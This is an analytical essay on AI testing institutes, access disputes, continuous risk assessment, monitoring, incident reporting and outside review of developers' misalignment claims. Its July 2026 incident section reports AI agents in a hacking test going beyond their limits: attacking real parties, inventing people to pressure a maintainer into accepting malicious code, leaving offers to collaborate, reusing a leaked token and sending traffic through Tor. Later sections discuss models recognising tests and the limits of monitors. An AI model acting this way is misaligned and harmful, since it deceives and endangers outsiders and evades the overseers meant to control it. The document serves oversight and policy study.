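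Shared software can hide errors, and the risk grows as more institutes use it. The three institutes found the fault in Singapore's maths test only because their scores disagreed. If all three had used the same faulty code, they would probably all have reported about 90% and taken the match as confirmation. Institutes that build on Inspect therefore need to check some results with software that someone else wrote.

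### The White House request

In September 2026 UK AISI's lack of a legal right to see models became more than a theoretical weakness.

At the start of the month, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, to approved American organisations only. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had bypassed UK AISI for the first time. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. In the same week, UK AISI tested OpenAI's new model, Astra, which OpenAI rated as "critical" for hacking ability. Outsiders could not tell why OpenAI had shared its model and Anthropic had not.

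On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also gave the reason that "they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment.

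Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated these as models that UK AISI would not get to test, but neither company confirmed this.

The official's account of the policy fits the Astra test only if American agencies had finished with Astra first, which they may have. In that case the White House was asking for priority, and UK AISI would still get its turn. But developers set release dates, so a tester who has to wait for another government can easily end up testing a model that the public already has. That would be too late for the main practical benefit UK AISI offers, which is the chance to fix weaknesses before release.

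On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied privately, and that UK AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). UK AISI has since published results for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model it had missed, which is better evidence of the reversal than an unattributed newspaper report.

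Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. If Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of the same request, as Butcher reports, the interruption lasted at least five weeks. Before the dispute, Herbie Bradley had called the institute's partnership with the US government "very robust", because Britain and the United States belong to the Five Eyes, a group of five countries that share intelligence. Although the partnership recovered quickly, a third country would probably struggle to plan around a reference institute that loses its newest material whenever the US government asks.

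Nothing prevents it from happening again. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports, citing CNBC, that the US government now has to approve the partners who receive early models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute that. Foreign testers' access to open-weight models is much more secure. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the American review covers only closed models, and no government can stop a foreign tester from obtaining weights that are already online.

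A law could give UK AISI a right of access, as the Commons committee wants, but it would not settle a dispute like this one, because a British statute cannot oblige an American company to ignore its own government, especially when that government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

#### Secrecy and the choice of harms

Apart from access, another problem with using UK AISI or CAISI as the single reference is that both concentrate on national security. A country that relied on them would get plenty of evidence about hacking and pathogens, but much less about, say, how a model treats people who speak a minority language. This focus also encourages secrecy. Classified knowledge makes a government's tests realistic, but the government cannot share it with a foreign laboratory that wants to repeat them.

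A more ordinary problem is that some results are not published. British ministers will not say which models the institute has tested. Its results inform its work with companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, so some governments presumably learn more than the public does. A government that isn't one of those counterparts sees only what others have chosen to publish. If UK AISI and the developers tend to publish the results that suit them, the public record will be misleading even if every figure is correct.

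### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's own testing went badly wrong two months before the access dispute. To compare an established simulated network with a new one, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, AI agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the remaining two in a single run. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

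In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access to fetch tools, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters. Both choices were common practice among testers. The instructions named the systems that the agents could attack but gave no rules for using the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve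 the task properly, so the mistake does not fully explain their behaviour.

The first of these actions came on 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when UK AISI's security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within about an hour. They caught the problem through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. An agent that had sent its traffic by an ordinary route might have continued for longer.

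The incident also made the test's results less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. Earlier runs therefore contaminated later ones, and the usual confidence intervals, which assume independent attempts, do not apply.

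During the pause that followed, UK AISI changed its defaults so that staff now have to justify giving a model internet access. Its new live monitoring can block actions as well as flag them. The institute also added checks that each task can be solved within the rules, and began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped UK AISI, which had resumed most of its testing by 1 October.

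For almost eleven weeks, from 28 July to 11 October, UK AISI lacked some of its riskiest tests, early access to some American models, or both, which made it a less dependable reference.

#### Copying a method that ages

UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it wrote afterwards that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Any institute that had copied its set-up in the spring would have copied the same fault. A small new institute might have been worse off than UK AISI, because it is less likely to have security staff who spot odd traffic within days, and running a hacking test without that monitoring may be more dangerous than not testing at all.

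Other parts of the method also go out of date, including token limits. A laboratory that buys a calibrated set of scales gets a date by which to have them checked again. A borrowed AI test similarly needs a version number, a list of the models it has been tried on, and a date after which the borrower should check whether it is still safe and still hard enough. The Playbook partly meets this need, as UK AISI calls it a snapshot and promises to update it. Borrowers will get the updates only if they keep in touch, which is one use for the agreements that UK AISI made with Australia's institute in May and with Germany in June.

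Countries that rely on another country's institute can also write their own rules for the parts that worry them most. On 12 November, Australia's government published *Securing AI testing environments* for organisations that test AI agents with access to code, tools or networks. It advises them to give agents short-lived credentials, rehearse an emergency shutdown, and not rely only on prompts or the model's own safeguards to keep an agent in bounds. UK AISI learned from its own bad experience that prompts and model safeguards are not enough.

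#### Does disclosure count in its favour?

The incident could easily count against UK AISI more than it should. The public knows about it because the institute published the number of runs, named the models, described its own mistakes and released a technical report. It also planned an independent review by METR. In October, UK AISI (2026) analysed why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. By then, its researchers had turned the episode into a new evaluation and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

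Other testers had used similar settings. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a private security firm that tests its models, had mistakenly connected a test to the internet, and that a model then broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. An institute that has reported no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for any. A laboratory that publishes its errors is a better reference than one with a spotless record that nobody can examine, because others can correct for faults they know about.

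UK AISI chose to disclose the incident, but it could choose differently next time. The British government is also much less open about which models it tests than UK AISI has been about its mistake. An institute that serves as a reference for other countries needs to be open about both.

### Method, result or decision?

Whether one institute can serve as the reference depends on what other governments want to take from it.

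| What a government borrows | What it has to trust | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A method, such as a test built in Inspect | That the test suits its purpose and is not out of date | Get the model, run the test and interpret the score |
| A result, such as three network takeovers in ten attempts | Also that the other institute ran the test properly, on the version its own citizens will use | Work out what the score means for its own hospitals |
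| A decision, such as allowing a release | Also that the other government faces similar dangers and weighs them in a similar way | Nothing |

Borrowing a method requires the least trust, because the borrower can inspect and try it. UK AISI already serves as a reference in this sense. But whoever designs a method chooses which harms to test for, which attacker to imagine and how hard to push the model. A government that adopts a British test also adopts those choices, and should at least know what they were.

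Accepting another institute's result is riskier, because the borrower has to know exactly which model the institute tested, with which safeguards, and whether the developer changed it afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. National measurement institutes accept each other's certificates because they regularly measure the same object separately and compare results. There are no comparisons on that scale for closed frontier models. UK AISI and its American counterpart have tested several models jointly, beginning with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but a joint test does not show whether two teams working separately would have reached the same result. Until such comparisons exist, another government could reasonably act on an alarming British result, but it should be slower to treat a reassuring one as clearance.

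UK AISI does not offer decisions, and these are the hardest thing for countries to share, even when their governments accept the same test result. Suppose the model that gets into the replica hospital in four attempts out of ten can do the same to any real hospital with the same vulnerable software. If 10% of hospitals run that software in one country and 60% in another, a single attempt on a randomly chosen hospital succeeds 4% of the time in the first country and 24% in the second. The first government could sensibly allow the release and the second could sensibly refuse it, even if both trust the test.

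In practice, the method, the result and the decision are harder to separate. If a government cannot test a model and sees no results for it, it has in effect accepted somebody else's decision once the model goes on sale in its territory. The American review leaves most countries in that position. They can see that a model has been released, but not the benchmark used or the score it received, so they cannot judge whether the decision suits them.

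One country's institute might not work as the reference for others. The White House official said in September that the administration wanted time to secure American systems before its partners received the models. Once it had done so, a release could look tolerable in Washington while hospitals in Nairobi were still running unpatched software.

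## What does continuous risk assessment require?

A test before release examines one version of a model, with particular tools and safeguards, at one time. The developer may later train the model further, connect it to customers' email and payment systems, or let it work longer on each task. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards in the short time between UK AISI's test and the launch. People also find new ways to misuse models that have not changed. In February 2026, UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers that had been satisfied with their filters in January then had reason to test them again.

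Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, argues that evaluation has to continue after deployment because a system's behaviour takes shape through contact with real users, data and tools. The argument is strongest for agents. In the July 2026 incident, agents found and used accounts that other agents had left on the internet. Few testers would have thought to include such accounts in a test replica.

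Models can also cause harm before release. In its October 2026 paper on best practice, UK AISI argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially as risks now emerge during development. The British prime minister had promised in September to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Sina Finance's *英国机构呼吁加强前沿AI安全管理* (2026), a brief from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the paper's view that an unreleased model can create risks during training, internal use and evaluation. The paper is not binding, so what happens in those stages depends mostly on each developer's own policy and on a few legal duties.

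Continuous assessment is a cycle. The developer decides in advance which events will prompt a new test. It runs quick tests during training, then makes a fuller assessment before its own staff use the model and again before the public does. After release, the developer monitors use, investigates incidents and revises its judgement of the risk. If the risk has become unacceptable, it restricts or withdraws the model.

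### What should prompt a new test?

The EU's Code of Practice requires "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the developer sets in its framework. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training computation or a stage of development. It can also be a change in who has access to the model, what tools it has, or how much computing time it gets for each task. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. If they give a worrying result, or if an incident raises doubts, the developer must test more thoroughly or repeat the full assessment.

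Tests triggered only by the amount of computation can leave much of a model's training unchecked. Suppose the Californian company in the earlier example tests its model when training passes 10²⁵ operations and each time the total doubles. The tests come at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times 10²⁵. Training ends at 30 times 10²⁵, so almost half of it takes place after the last light test. Adding a test every four weeks would close that gap. A computation trigger can also miss a short final stage of training that uses little computing power but teaches the model to handle hacking tools.

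Each test costs money. Ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated network at the full token limit use a billion tokens, so testing at five checkpoints would use five billion. A developer can avoid most of this use by running short tasks first and testing on the network only when scores on those tasks jump. UK AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough and continues testing where uncertainty is high.

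Developers' own policies cover much of what continuous risk assessment requires. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they commonly say when and how often to run evaluations, including during training and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting deployment or development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards against it are ready. Without such conditions, a developer could learn from a test during training that its model is becoming dangerous, but would have no commitment to stop.

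OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a stricter rule for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The developer would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. To make a safety case for a training run, the developer has to predict what the model will be able to do by the end, and the light tests provide some of the best evidence for that prediction.

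The Code also requires a developer to update the report it gave the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, materially different use of the model, a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one, and research showing that the original tests were misleading. When the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. For events outside its control, it gets a reasonable time, which the Code does not fix in days.

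The phrase "a similar one" could be read broadly. After the July incident, every signatory with a model comparable to Claude Mythos 5 arguably had to consider whether its own assessment was still valid.

### Use inside the company

Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Developers generally use their best models internally for weeks or months before any public release. During that time, a model may write code for the company's own systems and help train its successor. If the model tends to get round restrictions, that would matter first on the developer's own network.

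SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code all require plans for managing the risks of internal use, as Maheshwari and colleagues point out, but none makes a developer wait for approval. The Code's fixed deadlines for a full assessment run from the date the model reaches the market. Internal use prompts only a light test, and only if the developer has chosen it as a trigger. SB 53 is more explicit, requiring a large developer to review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model extensively inside the company. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Six weeks of internal use can fall between two quarterly summaries, so the state could first hear about a model after the public does.

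*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes replacing this discretion with a waiting period. A developer would file a hash of each checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. The developer could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. It could continue training in the meantime, because a rule that stopped training would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

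The hash lets an auditor confirm that the model in use is the one the company tested. But a developer that fixes a dangerous fault changes the weights, which produces a new hash and starts a new wait. annawang allows an auditor to release a named checkpoint early, but only to deal with a specific emergency, so a company might have to keep using the faulty version until the wait for the fixed one ends. The waiting period also doesn't ensure good testing, since ten days of poor testing would satisfy it.

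GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's continuously check the quality of that testing and report at least quarterly.

### Is every six months often enough?

For a developer's most capable models on the market, the Code requires an updated report at least every six months. The frontier moves a long way in that time. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. If the trend continues, the frontier grows over *t* months by a factor of

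2^(*t*/3.6).

Over six months, that gives a growth factor of about 3.2. METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, or a bit more than three working days. Six months later, the best models would reach about 86 hours, or more than two working weeks.

A developer that waits between reviews therefore has to allow for how much its models could improve before the next one. Suppose it decides it needs stronger safeguards before any model reaches a horizon of 100 hours on hacking tasks, and its models improve at METR's rate. It has to start work on the safeguards well before a model reaches 100 hours, because a model could pass that threshold between reviews.

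| Time between reviews | Growth of the frontier | Horizon at which the developer must act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 82 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 56 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 31 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 10 hours |

California and the Code both require developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, the interval in the table's last row. The table is calculated as if progress were smooth, but a new model can bring a sudden jump in capability. It also applies a trend from software tasks to a hacking threshold. Narayan reported to Parliament a five-month doubling time for cyber tasks, which gives a factor of 2.3 over six months, although the newest models were ahead of that trend.

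Fixed review dates are a poor way to keep up with a developer's new models. Anthropic went from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 at the start of September. Reviews in April and October would have missed both the June and September launches. Requiring a reassessment for each new model would have covered them, and a half-yearly review is useful mainly as a backstop.

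If its weights stay the same, a released model with a 27-hour horizon in December will have roughly the same horizon in June, unless someone gives it better prompts, more tools or a larger token budget. It does not become 3.2 times as capable in six months. A horizon 3.2 times as long also does not mean 3.2 times the risk, because METR's measure does not account for who is using the model or how well their targets defend themselves. An old model's marginal risk may fall, because attackers can get something better elsewhere and defenders can use newer models to patch their systems. But attackers can also use those newer models to find jailbreaks for the old one.

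Under the Code, a developer can skip the half-yearly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The first exemption avoids pointless paperwork, but it depends only on whether the model has changed. The risk also changes if somebody else publishes a jailbreak or a hospital system starts to depend on the model. The developer would then have to reopen the assessment under its general duty, which it can do only if it notices the change.

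### Watching a model in use

In 2025 CAISI held three workshops and reviewed the literature to find out how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment. NIST (2026) published the results in March as AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. People across the field agreed that monitoring was necessary, but NIST found best practices, validated methods and even common terms "still nascent and scattered". Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, including field studies and incident monitoring. RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*, a blog post from a software vendor, lists the NIST report's six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. An organisation could do the first two well, and run a reliable service that usually gives good answers, without knowing that a criminal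 is using it.

AI 800-4 covers AI systems in general and draws on workshops, which can show what practitioners find difficult but not how often monitoring fails. It is still sobering to read alongside the Code, which requires developers to monitor their models after release but lets them choose the methods. The Code's suggestions include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, payments to people who find faults, monitoring of public forums and software repositories, and logging that protects privacy.

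#### A hundred misuses in a hundred million conversations

Misuse is rare and filters make mistakes, so most of the conversations that staff review will be innocent, which adds to both the loss of privacy and the cost of staff. Suppose that a model handles 100 million conversations a day, and that 100 of them are serious attempts to get help with an attack. A filter that catches 90% of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations would flag 90 real attempts and about 100,000 innocent conversations. If each review takes two minutes, the developer would need more than 400 full-time reviewers, who would read about 1,100 innocent conversations for every real attempt.

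Suppose a second filter, applied to the flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. About 1,080 conversations remain, of which 81 are real, and five people can read them all in a day. The number of innocent people whose conversations a stranger reads falls by 99%. But the two filters together miss 19 of the 100 attackers, up from 10 with the first filter alone. A developer that wants to catch more attackers has to read more private conversations, hire more people, or build a better filter. An attacker can also split one project into many harmless-looking requests across several accounts, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time will miss. Linking the accounts would help, but it would reduce privacy further.

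Agents are harder to monitor than conversations, because the harm may lie in a long series of actions that nobody asked for. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. A developer that relies on a monitor therefore has to keep testing the monitor as well as the model. UK AISI has begun testing frontier companies' internal monitors, using its own staff as attackers.

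#### Customers the developer cannot see

A bank or a defence ministry may run a model on its own servers, so that its requests never reach the developer, or insist on a contract under which the developer keeps no records. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* lists infrastructure visibility and data sharing among the gaps that NIST identified, and both gaps are widest for these customers. The developer can require them to run an approved filter, keep their own logs and report incidents, but it cannot easily check that they comply, and a customer may be reluctant to report an incident that reveals its own mistake.

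In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. The workshop's report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists how to divide responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work. Until that is settled, each party can assume that another is doing the monitoring.

### When something goes wrong

In their guidance on incidents, NIST, NSA and CISA define a *control incident* as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not. Neither definition requires harm, so an organisation can learn from an agent that exceeded its operator's limits but did no damage.

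Most of the advice on preparation is standard in network security. Organisations should give an agent only the access it needs, allow connections only to approved addresses, use a new computer for each task and discard it afterwards, and state the task's limits in the instructions. They should also assume that agents will often find and exploit any mistake in the set-up, run drills, and decide in advance how to score an incident's severity. UK AISI's July test lacked several of these measures. A list of approved addresses would probably have stopped the agents from reaching real people. Discarding the computers after each run would not have removed the accounts that later agents found, because those were on public websites.

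The word "instructed" can be hard to apply. If an attacker plants a malicious instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the three agencies do not treat that instruction as a cause of a control incident, though the result may still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An organisation may need weeks to find out which kind of incident it has had.

Japan AISI's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) starts from that uncertainty. It points out that organisations often detect an AI incident as an ordinary security problem and discover only later that AI was involved. Complex dependencies between models, data and outside services make the cause hard to trace. A model's behaviour also varies from run to run, so investigators may not be able to reproduce it. The guide treats incidents as inevitable and asks how well an organisation can observe what a system is doing (*observability*)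 and how precisely it can limit the effects (*controllability*).

A bank needs both if its AI agent starts sending payments to the wrong accounts. If staff can trace the fault to one tool and switch that tool off, customers can still use everything else. If they can't find the fault, they have to shut down the whole service, and if they have no off switch, they can't stop the payments even after finding it. The framework is conceptual, and Japan AISI illustrates it with future scenarios, so nobody yet knows how much it would shorten a real incident. It also describes AI as updating itself in operation. That is truer of the documents, memory and tools around a frontier model than of its weights, which normally stay fixed until the developer changes them.

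#### Who has to be told, and when?

The EU, California and New York have all written reporting duties, with very different ideas of what counts.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious security breach, including theft of the weights | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after loss of control or tampering with or theft of the weights; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Much as in California |
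| First report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Later reports | Every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that | None required | None comparable to the EU's |
| Who receives it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services | The new office in the state's financial regulator |

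Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's network and two patients die. The developer learns on 1 March that its model was involved. Under the Code, it must submit its first report by 11 March, or by 3 March if the disruption to the hospital was serious and irreversible. Under SB 53, it may not have to report the incident, because two deaths fall far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe and nobody lost control of the model, which followed the criminals' instructions.

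If a hostile government copies a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer must tell the AI Office within five days. California's definition covers theft only if it leads to death or injury, and by then the warning has lost most of its value. New York's deadline is shorter, but that does not help if its definition excludes the theft.

The July incident would probably have escaped all three sets of reporting duties, because UK AISI found no real-world harm. California's definition covers deception only when it is aimed at the developer, and the agents deceived a stranger who maintained a software project. Under the Code, the incident could still count as a near miss and require a developer to revise its assessment. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to fill gaps that include the lack of mandatory incident reporting, enforceable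 containment rules and whistleblower protection. Whistleblowers matter because a company's staff may be the only people who know about a near miss.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an association of frontier AI companies, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The companies have an obvious interest in longer deadlines. The EU's staged reports largely meet the objection, since a developer can say within two days that its model seems to have been involved and give the explanation two months later. The Forum also warns that governments should not assume that a duty to report gives anyone the ability to respond, which is harder to answer. A report sent to an office in Sacramento doesn't help the hospital unless someone in that office can warn other hospitals with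 the same software. The public will also learn little from reports under SB 53, because the state keeps them confidential and publishes only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

### Taking a model back

If a reassessment shows that the risk is no longer acceptable, the Code requires the developer to bring it back within its limits. The developer can add safeguards, restrict who may use the model, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and the Commission can demand the same measures. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can do most of this within hours, for example by removing one tool, closing a group of accounts or returning everyone to the previous version. The more customers have built the model into their work, the more damage a sudden withdrawal does, so a developer needs to keep an older version running and tell customers in advance how it would switch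 them over. Copies on customers' own servers take longer to deal with because the developer has to ask each customer to stop using them.

None of this works for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot read users' conversations, update downloaded copies or switch them off. UK AISI's work also suggests that safeguards built into the weights may not last. It tested one such safeguard by removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models. The filtering was effective and selective, but further training could undo it.

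The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do the later assessments before release. It has to test the model in the form an attacker might use a year later, with its refusals trained away, better tools and a larger token budget. After release, the developer can still watch public repositories and forums for dangerous modified versions, as the Code suggests, and warn the people at risk. Because the model can't be recalled, the response is to patch the systems it could be used to attack, such as those in hospitals.

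Closed models can provide some of that warning. UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. When a closed model first takes over a simulated network, defenders can expect a similar model to be available for download within about half a year, and attackers will be able to use it without any filter. If reviews happen only every six months, all of that time could pass before anyone acts on the result.

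A developer can also run a new model only on its own servers before publishing the weights. It can then observe real use, look for misuse that the tests missed, and still decide not to publish. Moonshot planned to wait 11 days before publishing Kimi K3's weights, which gave the British and American institutes time for their preliminary test.

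## Who checks a developer's own assessment?

Developers carry out most of the assessment cycle themselves, and even one that takes it seriously can miss things. In August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of the dangers of its own models. In it, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap that it had not noticed earlier in a classifier, a program that screens for misuse. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four threats Anthropic assessed had become more severe since the previous edition, though neither was rated above "low".

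### What an outsider needs

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing at that stage comes too late to prevent any harm the model did during internal use. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model, and evaluators can't learn this by giving the model tasks. They therefore need access to the model, monitoring logs, incident records and staff who will answer questions.

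The checker also needs enough time. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as a sign of adequate time for most evaluations, much longer than the few days government testers sometimes get.

Freedom to publish matters because a developer could otherwise release the favourable reviews and withhold the rest. An evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model also has a reason to be lenient with the current one. A fixed contract would reduce that pressure, as would requiring the developer to give public reasons for ending the work. Apollo Research obtained a weaker protection from OpenAI, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". OpenAI could still restrict what Apollo sees, but Apollo could disclose those restrictions.

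The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has tried to turn such demands into a minimum standard, AEF-1, which sets conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. Evaluators wrote the standard and it is voluntary, so a developer can offer less without breaking any rule. But a small evaluator can cite it when negotiating with a very large company, rather than relying only on its own requests.

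### Testing a model and checking an argument

Suppose a developer reports that its model failed to get into the replica hospital in ten attempts, and concludes that the model poses little risk to real hospitals. An outside tester can repeat the ten attempts, while a reviewer of the argument checks whether the conclusion follows from the result. Even if the result is correct, the argument could be wrong because the replica is harder to break into than most hospitals, or because the developer forgot that its own staff use a version with the safeguards off.

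There is a lot to review in the argument about misalignment in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The report's contents list sets out eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely.

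Anthropic supports that last claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. It judges each one to make severe, pervasive misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". To get from there to "very unlikely", the four have to add to one another. In terms of odds, if each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of misalignment by a factor *r*, then

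odds after = odds before × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × *r*₄.

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1 and each of four pieces of evidence, taken alone, divides them by three. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If they all depend on one shared assumption, and together count for no more than one alone, the odds fall only to 1 to 3, or 25%. A reviewer who spotted the shared assumption could therefore raise the estimated probability about twentyfold without running any new tests.

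Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That would weaken the evidence from its alignment tests and, if earlier models did the same, from its reassuring experience with those models.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

METR reviewed this part of the report. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The argument centres on Claude Mythos 5, which took most of the actions in UK AISI's July incident, and on a second model that Anthropic identifies only as "Model 2".

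Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had none of the wider access that Anthropic had announced for METR five days before they published. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After feedback, METR changed some wording and clarified some points, but did not change its conclusions.

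METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had left out of the public one led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

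Much the same is true of a car with poor brakes that cannot go faster than walking pace. The car is unlikely to kill anyone, but that does not show that the brakes work, and the owner should not fit a bigger engine.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 0.1%. If the next model is just as likely to be misaligned and faces the same safeguards, but has a 50% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 5%. That is 50 times as high, even though the developer's alignment work has not got worse. These figures are invented, and neither METR nor Anthropic published any like them, but they show why METR's agreement in October covers the July models and should offer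 little reassurance about their successors. Time horizons on software tasks are doubling every few months, so an argument that rests on limited ability will not hold for long.

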